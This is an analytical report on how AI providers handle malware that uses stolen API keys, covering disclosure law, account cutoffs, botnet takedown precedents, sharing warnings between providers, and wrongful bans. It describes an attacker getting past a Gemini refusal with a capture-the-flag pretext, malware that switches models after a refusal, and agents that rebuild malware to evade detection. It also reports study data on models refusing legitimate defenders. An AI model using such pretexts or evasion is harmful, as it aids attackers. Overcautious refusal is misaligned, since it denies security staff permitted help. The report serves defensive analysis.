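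Exceptions let a company disclose information with the right person's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The second exception seems to apply when someone uses a provider's service with stolen keys. It is less clear whether it applies when an attacker pays the bill and harms only other people. The emergency exception might cover malware that was disabling a hospital, but would rarely cover password theft.

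When no exception applies, investigators need legal process, and more revealing records require stronger grounds.

| What investigators want | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| The customer's name, address, payment details and login times | A subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's approval |
| Other account records, such as a log of requests without their text | A court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
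| Prompts and outputs, if the Act treats them as communications | A search warrant based on probable cause |

Investigators can also tell a company, without a judge's approval, to preserve records for 90 days while they apply for one of these, and can renew the request for another 90. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so the prompts may be gone unless investigators send the request early. A preservation request can't recover text that the provider has already deleted or never stored.

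#### Whether prompts are communications

It is unclear how far the Act protects prompts and outputs. Part of it covers services that let people send messages to each other, which may not include sending prompts to a machine. Another part covers companies that process data for customers, which seems closer, but it applies only if the company has no right to read the data for purposes other than storage and processing. Many providers reserve the right to review prompts for abuse, and some use them for training, so a court might decide that the Act doesn't cover them. Those providers could then disclose the text voluntarily without violating the Act, though their contracts and other privacy laws might still prevent it.

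It is also unclear whose consent would allow a provider to disclose prompts and outputs. The recipient of a message can normally agree to disclose it, and a provider could argue that it is the recipient of every prompt and the author of every output. This argument would probably meet resistance, because accepting it would leave customers with very little protection under the Act. If a key is stolen, the account holder might be able to consent to disclosing the thief's prompts. Most victims would presumably agree, but the law was not written for accounts used by both a customer and a thief.

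Courts have not settled these questions, so a cautious provider will treat prompts like emails and wait for a warrant unless an exception clearly applies. Forbes reported in October 2025 that US Homeland Security investigators had obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records in a child abuse case. In practice, a warrant is the dependable route, whether or not the Act requires one.

### Orders from European investigators

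European police used to get evidence held in another country mainly through requests between governments, which could take months. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. It covers companies that offer services in the EU even if they store the data elsewhere.

A production order requires the provider to hand over data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order requires it to keep data for 60 days, which the authorities can extend by 30. Prosecutors can order the disclosure of a customer's identity for any crime. An order for contents requires a judge and, in general, a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although attacks on computer systems qualify separately. A provider that doesn't comply can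 face a fine of up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Regulation applies to companies that let users communicate with each other, or that process data for users where storage is "a defining component" of the service. An ordinary model API does not clearly do either. A customer sends text to get an answer, and any copy the provider keeps for abuse monitoring is incidental. Under zero data retention, the provider may keep no copy. A chatbot that saves conversations fits the definition better, and so does the Assistants API that SesameOp used to store messages. No court has yet decided whether the Regulation covers an ordinary model API. It clearly covers domain registrars, so European investigators may find it easier to identify the owner of a reseller's website than the sender of a prompt.

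Even when the Regulation applies, an order covers only data that the provider already has when the order arrives, so it can't require the provider to start recording an attacker's future requests. Orders also normally go to the company that decides how personal data is used, and model providers often describe themselves as only processing data for their business customers. Investigators can go straight to the provider if contacting the customer would harm the investigation, as it would if the customer were the attacker.

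American providers may face conflicting legal obligations. If the Stored Communications Act covers prompts, it generally bars a US company from giving them directly to a foreign government unless the two governments have an agreement that allows it. The Regulation lets a provider raise such a conflict, and a court in the country that issued the order then decides how to resolve it. Orders for customers' names and payment details create fewer conflicts because the Act does not stop a company from giving these to foreign authorities.

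### Private companies in government operations

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that allows private companies to take part in government hacking operations against foreign criminals. The memorandum doesn't let a company act alone, and a provider doesn't need it to close an account. It could matter if malware calls a model but receives commands from a server abroad, as NIK C2 does.

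The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) provides for two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer system without its owner's permission to collect information. In an effects operation, the company disrupts or destroys systems or data. Companies must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Two officials, one from each department, run the program and must review every operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or would count as a use of force under international law.

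The US anti-hacking law exempts authorised investigative work by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum is evidently meant to bring companies within that exemption, since it places everything they do under the government's control. It tells officials to write procedures that include:

- a Justice Department review, and a judge's approval where the law requires it, for activity directed at an American
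- an immediate stop and a report to the government if a company accidentally targets an American or a computer in the United States
- a yearly review of each company
- power for the departments to demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would lose if it broke its contract

These limits rule out much of what a provider might want to do. A company couldn't routinely use the program to clean malware from American victims' computers. The targets must be foreign groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one. That would exclude APT28, which Western governments identify as a Russian military intelligence unit. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence connects it to a government.

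A model provider could contribute threat information without hacking anyone. The memorandum lets participating companies make commercial agreements to receive threat information that other businesses collect in their normal work, and use it to propose operations. A provider could fairly easily share a server address from a malware sample. Sharing prompts would be riskier, because the memorandum can't override the Stored Communications Act, and a court might treat a company working for the government as part of the government.

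#### Supporters and critics

The administration argues that American companies have skills and capacity that the government has failed to use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) traces the idea to a national cyber strategy from March 2026, which called on the government to "unleash the private sector". The argument has some merit because companies like Microsoft and Google see a large part of the world's malicious traffic, but they already share much of what they learn without breaking into any systems.

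Others were more wary. CyberScoop (2026) quoted an expert who called the memorandum a "pretty big shift" in US policy, and noted past reservations about involving private companies in offensive operations. Baccio (2026), in *Is Cyber missing the Marque?*, defends the memorandum against the common charge that it lets victims "hack back" at their attackers, on the grounds that the government has to oversee each operation. But Baccio also asks who will decide whether the evidence against a target is strong enough, and what happens when criminals and governments share servers, or when the target is an innocent person's computer that attackers are using as a relay.

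Anyone who has tried to trace malware through a stolen API key will know these problems. In the Coreflood case, a judge considered the evidence and published the limits on what the government could do. The memorandum lets two officials approve many foreign operations without a judge, partly under rules in a classified annex. That should be faster, but it gives outsiders less chance to notice a mistake.

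The memorandum gave officials 60 days to write the procedures, and they can't approve any operation that doesn't comply with those procedures. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) advised companies to wait for the details, due in mid-October, before deciding whether to take part. The program's first status report is due in February 2027.

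Baccio worries most about how another country will react when it discovers an American company's employees attacking computers inside its borders. US approval doesn't make the operation legal there, and the country could prosecute the employees or retaliate against the company. A large model provider has more to lose than a small specialist contractor because it has offices and customers in dozens of countries.

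## Cutting off access and coordinating with others

A provider can close an attacker's account without a court order, but it has to decide how much access to cut off, and when. The malware may carry on with another key if the provider cuts off too little, but too broad a cutoff also blocks customers who have nothing to do with the attack. Either way, the attacker may realise that someone has noticed the malware.

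### From one key to a whole feature

A provider has five main options. The table puts them in order of severity, starting with the one that normally affects the fewest people.

| Action | What it stops | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one key | Requests from every copy of the malware that uses the key | That the key has stopped working, but not why, because owners often replace keys |
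| Suspend the account | Requests with any of the account's keys, and the creation of new ones | That the provider objects to the account, especially if it sends a notice |
| Close linked accounts | Use of spare accounts that share, for example, a payment card or a prompt with the first | That the provider can connect the accounts, and perhaps how |
| Block a reseller | Access for the attacker and all the reseller's other customers | That the reseller has lost its supply, though not necessarily because of the malware |
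| Change a model or feature | Similar requests from any customer | Which requests now fail, and which variations still work |

If a provider closes linked accounts one at a time, the first closure gives the attacker a chance to move the malware to a new account. Closing them all together gives less warning, but the provider has to find them first, and the malware keeps working during the search.

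Changing the model so that it refuses certain requests affects even attackers the provider hasn't identified, but they can experiment with ways around the refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice systems, and got useful help. The attacker then began many other requests with the same excuse. Google later strengthened Gemini against this, but real contestants ask the same questions, so a stricter model may refuse them too.

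Malware with a fixed prompt can't improvise like this, although its author can. Withdrawing an old version of a model may not stop the malware either. PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to rewrite its own code, requested the latest version of one Gemini model, so it would have kept working when Google retired an older version. But it would also have switched automatically to any newer version that was better at refusing such requests.

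### What providers have said they did

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. Five months later, it reported that Google had disabled "the assets associated with this activity". Google didn't say when it disabled them, whether they were keys, projects or whole accounts, or whether the malware's author came back with a new key. Google DeepMind also used what it had learned to strengthen the classifiers and the model, so that Gemini would refuse similar requests.

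After Microsoft found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025, OpenAI disabled one API key and the account it belonged to. Microsoft didn't say when OpenAI did this or whether the attackers opened another account. The attackers had already been inside the victim's network for several months when Microsoft found the backdoor, so OpenAI may have been relaying their commands for much of that time.

Cutting off PROMPTSTEAL's access was Hugging Face's decision, because the malware probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens. In its account of the malware, Google doesn't say whether anyone revoked them. Google found newer samples, which show that development continued, but they don't show whether the attackers ever lost access.

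Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, attackers used Claude to build tools or run attacks. Anthropic writes that in each case it also improved its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from their victims. They used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A key stolen from METR also worked for three weeks. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but they show that a stolen key can keep working long enough for attackers to do serious harm.

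To judge a provider's response, an outsider would need to know when the malicious requests began, when the provider noticed them, when it cut off access, and whether the same malware returned. The accounts of PROMPTFLUX and SesameOp reveal at most when the provider noticed the requests. Providers have some reason to withhold exact dates, which could show attackers how long they can expect to go unnoticed. But without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider cut off access within an hour or after several months. After the US government acted against Coreflood, it published daily counts of infected machines. A provider could similarly report how many days an attacker had access without revealing how it detected the attacker.

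### Acting at once or watching first

Every time a model answers PROMPTSTEAL, another victim is likely to lose documents, so there is a strong reason to revoke the malware's API key immediately. But if the provider waits, the attacker may reveal more. An Iranian state-backed group, which Google calls TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the domain of its command-and-control (C2) server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that these details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. If Google had closed the account earlier, it might never have seen the script.

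People who use a model to develop malware keep sending it new material. Finished malware with a fixed prompt mostly repeats the same request, so the provider learns much less from the hundredth request than from the first. The provider can still learn who the victims are and whether other accounts send the same prompt.

#### Ten days in control of Torpig

The best-documented example of watching a botnet is a study of Torpig, which stole passwords and bank details, by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Infected machines calculated a new domain name each week from the date to find their C2 server, but the operators hadn't registered all the names in advance. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers worked out the calculation and registered the names for three weeks, starting on 25 January 2009. The machines then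 sent their stolen data to the researchers.

The team's two principles were to minimise harm to victims and to collect enough information to warn them. Its server acknowledged each delivery but never sent instructions. The researchers considered sending a blank configuration file, which might have stopped Torpig from targeting particular banking websites, but decided against it in case it disrupted an important computer, such as a hospital server.

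The researchers lost control of Torpig after ten days. Its operators used a second channel, the program that had originally installed Torpig, to distribute a version that calculated different domain names. A model provider would face the same problem with PROMPTSPY, whose operators can send out a new Gemini key through their own server.

In those ten days, the researchers counted about 182,800 infected machines. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports that Torpig had stolen the login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, and that the institutions were able to secure those accounts. Work with the police and internet providers also led to the suspension of the domains the criminals were using at the time. But in November 2009 about 50,000 infected machines were still online at once, and the researchers described the botnet as "virtually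 unscathed". Its operators had also adopted stronger encryption, which made their server harder to imitate, although they may have planned this anyway.

More than 75% of the infected machines the team saw during the ten days appeared in the first 48 hours, so most of the benefit of watching came early. A model provider might not benefit as early, because a new PROMPTSTEAL victim appears in its records only when the attack on that victim begins, whereas Torpig contacted its server every 20 minutes. The researchers also saw about 1.25 million network addresses, nearly seven for each infected machine, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses. A model provider that counted victims by address over several days could overcount just as badly. Counts of addresses over a single hour were within about 1% of the number of machines.

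The comparison with Torpig is limited because a provider that watches PROMPTSTEAL has to keep supplying the commands that steal the documents. While the researchers watched Torpig, the stolen data went to them instead of to the criminals, so their monitoring also disrupted the botnet.

#### Dittrich's two tests

In *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, Dittrich (2012) proposes that anyone considering action against a botnet ask whether the action is enough to achieve its objective and whether it is more likely to do good than harm.

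Whether revoking access is enough depends on the objective. Revoking PROMPTSTEAL's key might be enough to stop existing copies, but not to stop APT28. A provider that keeps watching instead also needs an objective, such as finding linked accounts, and a time limit, because otherwise it can always justify watching for another day.

Dittrich also compares nine well-known operations against botnets. Five used legal powers, and four of those succeeded at the first attempt. None of the four that relied on technical measures or voluntary cooperation did. The sample is small, and Microsoft and the US government also had more money and time to prepare, so the comparison doesn't prove that court orders made the difference. Dittrich thinks the failures probably happened because the attackers still controlled part of their infrastructure.

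The operation against the Mariposa botnet did poorly on the second question. A group of companies and researchers spent weeks fighting the botnet's operators for control. The operators retaliated by flooding the group's networks with traffic, which disrupted service for hours for other people on those networks. The operation eventually succeeded because one of the operators forgot to hide their network address when reconnecting, which led to an arrest.

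*Offensive Anti-Botnet* (Dittrich, 2013) describes a scale of responses, from doing nothing, through changing one's own systems and cooperating with others, to acting on other people's systems without their cooperation. Justifying a severe response depends partly on having used the milder ones responsibly. Most botnet takedowns are at the severe end. A provider that revokes a key changes only its own system, so it needs much less justification. Because this mild remedy is available, waiting is harder to defend.

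If malware needs the model to do harm, the provider should usually save its records, spend a few hours looking for linked accounts, and then close all the accounts at once. A longer wait is easier to justify with malware like VOLTA, which calls the model only after it has stolen the victim's data. But while it waited, the provider would still be helping a criminal decide which victims to exploit, and collecting more of the victims' private information.

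In future, attackers may also give providers less time to watch them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. An attacker could presumably monitor its API keys in the same way and, within minutes, replace any that stopped working.

### Could a provider run a sinkhole?

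Machines infected with Torpig switched to a backup domain if they didn't get a valid reply, so the researchers' server acknowledged every delivery. A provider faces a similar difficulty with VOLTA, which tries another model when it detects a refusal. To prevent the switch, the provider would have to return something that looked like a real answer but was useless to the attacker.

Two related ideas fall short of a sinkhole for malware that calls a model. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that when people try to copy Gemini by training their own models on its answers, Google has real-time defences that can make the copy perform worse. It didn't explain how these defences work or propose using them against malware. If a provider sent misleading answers to malware like PROMPTSTEAL, they would run on the victim's computer, which creates legal risks. The New York University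 proposal for marked documents is aimed at malware, but it blocks requests instead of deceiving the attacker.

Revoking a key gives the provider part of what a sinkhole offers. Copies of the malware keep sending the revoked key to the provider's servers, which reject the requests. The provider could record the addresses they come from to estimate how many machines are still infected. Neither Google's account of PROMPTFLUX nor Microsoft's account of SesameOp mentions doing this.

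### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. Each day, its early versions calculated 250 domain names where their author might leave instructions. Defenders could calculate the same names, but to block them they needed help from the companies that ran eight domain endings, such as .com and .org.

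The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and domain registries worked with ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. They registered or blocked the names before Conficker's author could use them.

The malware's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that registering all the names at market prices would have cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year, but ICANN waived its fees and most of the countries' registries cooperated. China's registry agreed quickly, while a few others said their national rules didn't allow it. By 1 April 2009, when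 the new version began looking for instructions, the group had blocked every name.

Members considered this their greatest success, but it required near perfection. In March, the group accidentally failed to register two or three of the names used by an earlier version (the study gives both figures), and some machines updated themselves. With the later version, a missed name would have reached only about 1% of infected machines, because each tried just 500 of the day's 50,000 names. But that version could also receive updates directly from other infected machines, and its author sent one this way on 8 April. At least five million computers were still infected when the study was written, and nobody had identified the author.

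The Rendon Group reports several problems that AI companies could expect to share:

- The email list grew to at least 300 people, and some members worried that Conficker's author might be reading it. The group split into smaller teams with separate tasks.
- Companies that sold security products didn't want competitors to profit from their data. The group kept the sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, a university, under agreed rules for sharing it.
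- Most members who discussed the US government's role felt that information went to it but did not come back. Some found their research copied into classified briefings without credit.
- Nearly everyone was a volunteer and many became exhausted. Several suggested hiring a small permanent staff, and the group never settled when its work would end.

ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also lists trust as critical to the group's success. Many core members already knew each other, which helped them start quickly, but some useful researchers stayed away because nobody had invited them.

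Conficker's defenders had an important advantage over AI companies because they could calculate in advance which domains the malware would contact, whereas nobody can predict which API keys an attacker will steal. However, responding to malware that calls models from four companies involves only those four, while blocking Conficker's domains involved more than a hundred registries.

### How AI companies share warnings

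A shared warning has to contain something other companies can use. An API key identifies an account only at the company that issued it. A copy of the malware is much more useful, because it may contain keys for several companies, along with the prompt. Sharing a prompt taken from a malware sample should also raise fewer privacy problems than sharing text from a customer's account.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Malware that calls a model would presumably count as a threat. But many of the companies involved in the published cases were not members at the time. Of the four companies whose models CLOSEDQUORUM can call, only Google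 belonged. Hugging Face, which PROMPTSTEAL used, did not, and neither did OpenRouter, which is in the best position to stop VOLTA's appraisals.

Companies also contact each other directly, as Microsoft did when it found SesameOp. This is probably quickest when they already work together, but a small provider in another country may not know whom to call. GitHub automatically sends keys that leak in public code to participating companies, which can then revoke them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance in January 2025 on how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents to it. Anyone can read public reports like Anthropic's, but some of the activity in its September 2026 report dated from the previous December, and few keys are likely to stay valid that long.

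*Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) found that most companies that acted alone against botnets improvised their methods. AI companies could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance whom to contact, what to send and how quickly to respond. A security researcher who finds malware containing several companies' API keys could then warn all of those companies at once.

### An example with four providers

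Suppose that a piece of malware has one key for each of four providers and can work with any of them. Each provider has a 70% chance of finding its own key. If they work separately, the chance that all four find and revoke their keys is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24%

The malware therefore keeps at least one working key about three quarters of the time, even though each provider is fairly good at finding its own keys. Something similar happened with the Pushdo botnet in August 2010, when, according to Dittrich, a security company approached the internet providers that hosted two thirds of the botnet's C2 servers. Spam fell for about 48 hours, until backup servers took over.

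Now suppose the first provider to find the malware sends a copy to the other three, and all four cut it off. The malware keeps its access only if all four miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. The providers therefore cut it off completely about 99% of the time.

These figures assume that each provider's chance of finding the malware doesn't depend on whether the others find it. In practice, the providers may all depend on the same researcher uploading the same file to VirusTotal. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of cutting off all four keys would be 70% with or without sharing. The real benefit of sharing is probably between these extremes, and is greatest when the providers look for malware in different ways.

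The 99% also depends on every provider acting on the warning. If each provider that missed the malware had a 90% chance of acting on another's warning, the chance of cutting off all four would fall to about 88%. If one provider shared its own findings but ignored the others' warnings, the chance would fall to 70%, because that provider would have to find its key without help.

The calculation also leaves out that the attacker can put four new keys into the next version of the malware, and the providers then have to start again. They would have a better chance the second time if the new version used the same prompt, because all four providers could already be looking for it.

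## Sparing victims, customers and researchers

Some botnet takedowns have seriously harmed bystanders. In two court-approved operations, Microsoft seized domains that other defenders were already using against the same malware (2013) and knocked millions of ordinary users' internet addresses offline (2014).

### No-IP and its 23 domains

No-IP runs a dynamic DNS service. Most home internet connections change their network address from time to time, so someone who wants to reach a security camera at home needs a name that always leads to the current address. No-IP supplies these names, called hostnames, under domains it owns, so each domain carries the hostnames of many unrelated customers.

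Criminals used No-IP for the same reason. Two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, found their controllers through No-IP hostnames, and Microsoft had detected them more than 7.4 million times in a year. On 19 June 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an order against No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks. The court granted it a week later without hearing from Vitalwerks. As Boscovich explained, the order made Microsoft responsible for answering queries about every hostname under 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft meant to redirect the malicious hostnames to a sinkhole and let the others work as usual.

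The filter failed as soon as Microsoft took over on 30 June. Microsoft called the failure a "technical error". Ullrich (2014), in *Microsoft No-IP Takedown*, thought Microsoft had overestimated what its Azure cloud service could handle. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) attributes the failure to misconfigured servers that couldn't answer the billions of queries No-IP usually received each day.

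The companies described the damage very differently. According to Krebs on Security (2014), Microsoft had listed more than 18,400 malicious hostnames, but No-IP found only about 2,000 of them still active. No-IP said that four million hostnames had gone offline. It later raised that count to nearly five million, belonging to 1.8 million customers, and put Microsoft's list at 22,000. Microsoft referred only to "some customers". No-IP had reason to emphasise the damage and Microsoft to play it down, but even No-IP's lower count and the longer version of Microsoft's list give about 180 hostnames offline for every one listed as malicious.

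Microsoft and No-IP also disagree about how long the outage lasted. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) reported Microsoft's statement that it had restored all service by 6 a.m. on 1 July, which No-IP called false. Microsoft returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last one the next day, and No-IP says service took up to another 24 hours to recover. A No-IP press release (2014) describes a student whose new phone app stopped working and got bad reviews, and a man who could no longer check on his aging father by camera.

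In a settlement announced on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently. No-IP says it would have removed the hostnames if Microsoft had called or emailed. Microsoft had argued that No-IP ignored repeated reports of abuse, and Microsoft did find malware that No-IP had missed. But Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Krebs that No-IP had always responded well to researchers and the police.

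Microsoft had justified its secrecy, as in the Waledac case, by citing the risk of alerting the botnets' operators. EFF, a digital rights group, replied that this was a reason to keep the case secret from the operators, but not from No-IP. That seems right, since No-IP could have told Microsoft how much traffic to expect. It could also have corrected a court filing in which Microsoft promised to let other hostnames through "if there are any such sub-domains at all".

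### Citadel and the researchers' sinkholes

In June 2013, Microsoft and the FBI acted against more than 1,400 botnets running Citadel, malware that stole online banking details. Microsoft redirected over 4,000 domains to its own sinkhole. A Swiss researcher who ran the botnet-tracking service abuse.ch found that these included more than 300 of the researcher's own sinkhole domains. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust* reports the researcher's estimate that security researchers already controlled nearly 1,000 of the 4,000. The researcher had set up a registry where anyone could check whether a domain was a sinkhole.

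The non-profit Shadowserver had been using records from those sinkholes to warn the owners of infected computers, according to Computerworld's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*. On 11 June, Jisc (2013), which runs Britain's academic network, told its members that reports of Citadel infections might fall in the coming weeks because of "this lack of visibility", a drop that a university could have mistaken for a fall in actual infections.

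Boscovich defended the operation for Microsoft in iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*. He said the first priority was to help victims recover quickly, and he promised to share Microsoft's sinkhole data with researchers and improve coordination. Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) estimates that the action freed at least two million computers. By late July, Microsoft said it had disrupted 88% of the botnets and that almost 40% of the infected computers were clean, according to TechCentral.ie's *FBI, Microsoft takedown blunts most Citadel botnets*.

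The abuse.ch researcher called the operation a publicity campaign with little effect on Citadel. If Microsoft's figures are right, that is hard to accept. The complaint about the sinkholes is much stronger, because seizing a domain that defenders already controlled took nothing from the criminals. The researcher also objected that Microsoft had sent new configuration files to infected computers without their owners' consent. Microsoft replied that the files only unblocked antivirus websites and that the court had allowed this.

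A year earlier, the Dutch security company Fox-IT had accused Microsoft of compromising international investigations by seizing domains used by the Zeus malware (Krebs on Security, 2012). The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, suggested that anyone planning a takedown first ask whether it would jeopardise a police investigation (Dark Reading, *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet*). A provider should ask the same question before revoking a key, since doing so may alert someone the police are watching.

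In both operations, Microsoft acted against more than the criminals' infrastructure. It took over No-IP's domains, even though malicious hostnames made up a tiny part of them. In the Citadel operation, it treated every domain on the list as the criminals' property, but about a quarter belonged to defenders.

### Keys and accounts with more than one user

A model provider can make the same mistake with an API key. If it revokes a key that a thief copied from a shop, it may also stop the shop's own customer service software.

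An aggregator's account resembles a No-IP domain even more closely. If Anthropic blocked OpenRouter because of VOLTA, it would cut off every OpenRouter customer who uses Claude. A provider should therefore first ask the aggregator to close the account responsible, unless it has good evidence that the aggregator is part of the scheme, as Google believes Jet Night is.

AI providers could also repeat the Citadel mistake. When researchers run a malware sample in a laboratory, it may send its prompt to the provider. If the provider closes every account that sent the prompt, it would ban the researchers along with the attacker. Researchers also write malware themselves, such as PromptLock, which analysts at first took for the work of criminals. AI companies could keep a shared list of declared research accounts, like the registry of sinkholes, but it would help only if they checked it before closing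 accounts.

#### A hospital's stolen key

Suppose a hospital has software that turns doctors' notes into letters and sends 1,200 requests an hour using one API key. Malware with a copy of the key sends 20 requests an hour, each from a new victim whose documents it then steals. The provider has three obvious choices: revoke the key immediately, halve the key's traffic and warn the hospital, or give the hospital a new key and revoke the old one once the new one is working.

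The table compares the results if the hospital takes one hour or 15 hours to install a new key. The 15-hour figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), which reported that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, waited that long to regain access after Anthropic suspended it in April 2026. The other numbers are invented. The example assumes that a limit blocks requests at random and that nobody retries a blocked request.

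| Provider's response | New victims, 1 hour | New victims, 15 hours | Hospital requests that fail, 1 hour | Hospital requests that fail, 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke immediately | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 18,000 |
| Halve the traffic and warn | 10 | 150 | 600 | 9,000 |
| Replace, then revoke | 20 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Revoking the key immediately harms the hospital until it installs the new one. If the provider instead lets the hospital replace the key before revoking the old one, the malware harms new victims in the meantime, and their loss is permanent because they can't get their documents back from the thief. Either way, the damage is 15 times greater if the hospital responds slowly, so an emergency contact who answers the phone at night could matter more than which option the provider chooses.

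The traffic limit harms both groups because it can't distinguish the hospital's requests from the malware's. A separate limit for each network address wouldn't help much, since each victim's machine sends only one request. Limits work better against LLMjacking, where the harm to the owner comes from the number of requests.

If the provider knows the malware's prompt, it can do better than any of these options by refusing only the requests that contain that prompt. The hospital could then replace the key without an interruption, and both kinds of harm would be close to zero, at least until the attacker changed the prompt.

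If the provider doesn't know the malware's prompt, the right choice depends on how it would affect each group. Revoking the key immediately is probably right if the malware needs the model to steal documents and the hospital's letters can wait. It would be much harder to justify if the hospital also used the key for urgent care, which the provider may not know. Replacing the key before revoking the old one makes more sense with malware like VOLTA, which calls the model only after the theft. If the key came from an infected hospital computer, as it could with NIK C2, the hospital has to clean that computer before it receives a new key.

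### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, which cut off the whole company. Belo had not lost any keys, and the suspension apparently resulted from a false positive. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, posted that Anthropic had given no real explanation and that the company could appeal only through a Google Form. His post had drawn wide attention by the time Belo regained access, so it is unclear whether a company without that publicity would have waited longer.

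Another case that month rests on one anonymous report. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, Hacker News user alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had woken up to find their Claude accounts suspended. Each received a personal email with a link to a personal appeal form, so alpinisme at first thought the ban affected only one person. The company's administrators had received no warning, and the company was still waiting for an answer more than a day later.

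Neither company is known to have had any connection to malware, but a provider that suspended an organisation because of one stolen key could cause the same disruption.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and on later editions, called *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

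| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the last period as in the one before, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, but it may also have reviewed appeals more generously or banned different kinds of users. The totals cover every reason for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so we can't tell from them how often Anthropic mistakes a customer for a malware operator.

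Appeals can't establish the overall rate of mistaken bans. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in early 2026, but about 97% of banned accounts never appealed. Many of those accounts presumably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, but some may have belonged to innocent people who gave up.

Anthropic's totals omit how long an appeal takes, which would be the most important figure for a hospital or a shop. Anthropic warns on its support page that replies are taking longer than usual. The page also says members of a suspended organisation can request a review with a button, which should save 70 people from filing separate appeals. API customers may get a warning before a ban, but Anthropic bases these warnings on activity across the entire API account, so a company with many products might have to work out for itself which key caused the trouble.

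### Security staff whom models refuse

A provider can also restrict a whole class of requests, such as questions about how malware works. This harms people who investigate attacks, because they have to discuss the same topics that attackers ask about.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, although every prompt came from a legitimate defender. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

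The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap, but when the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the first group of prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised.

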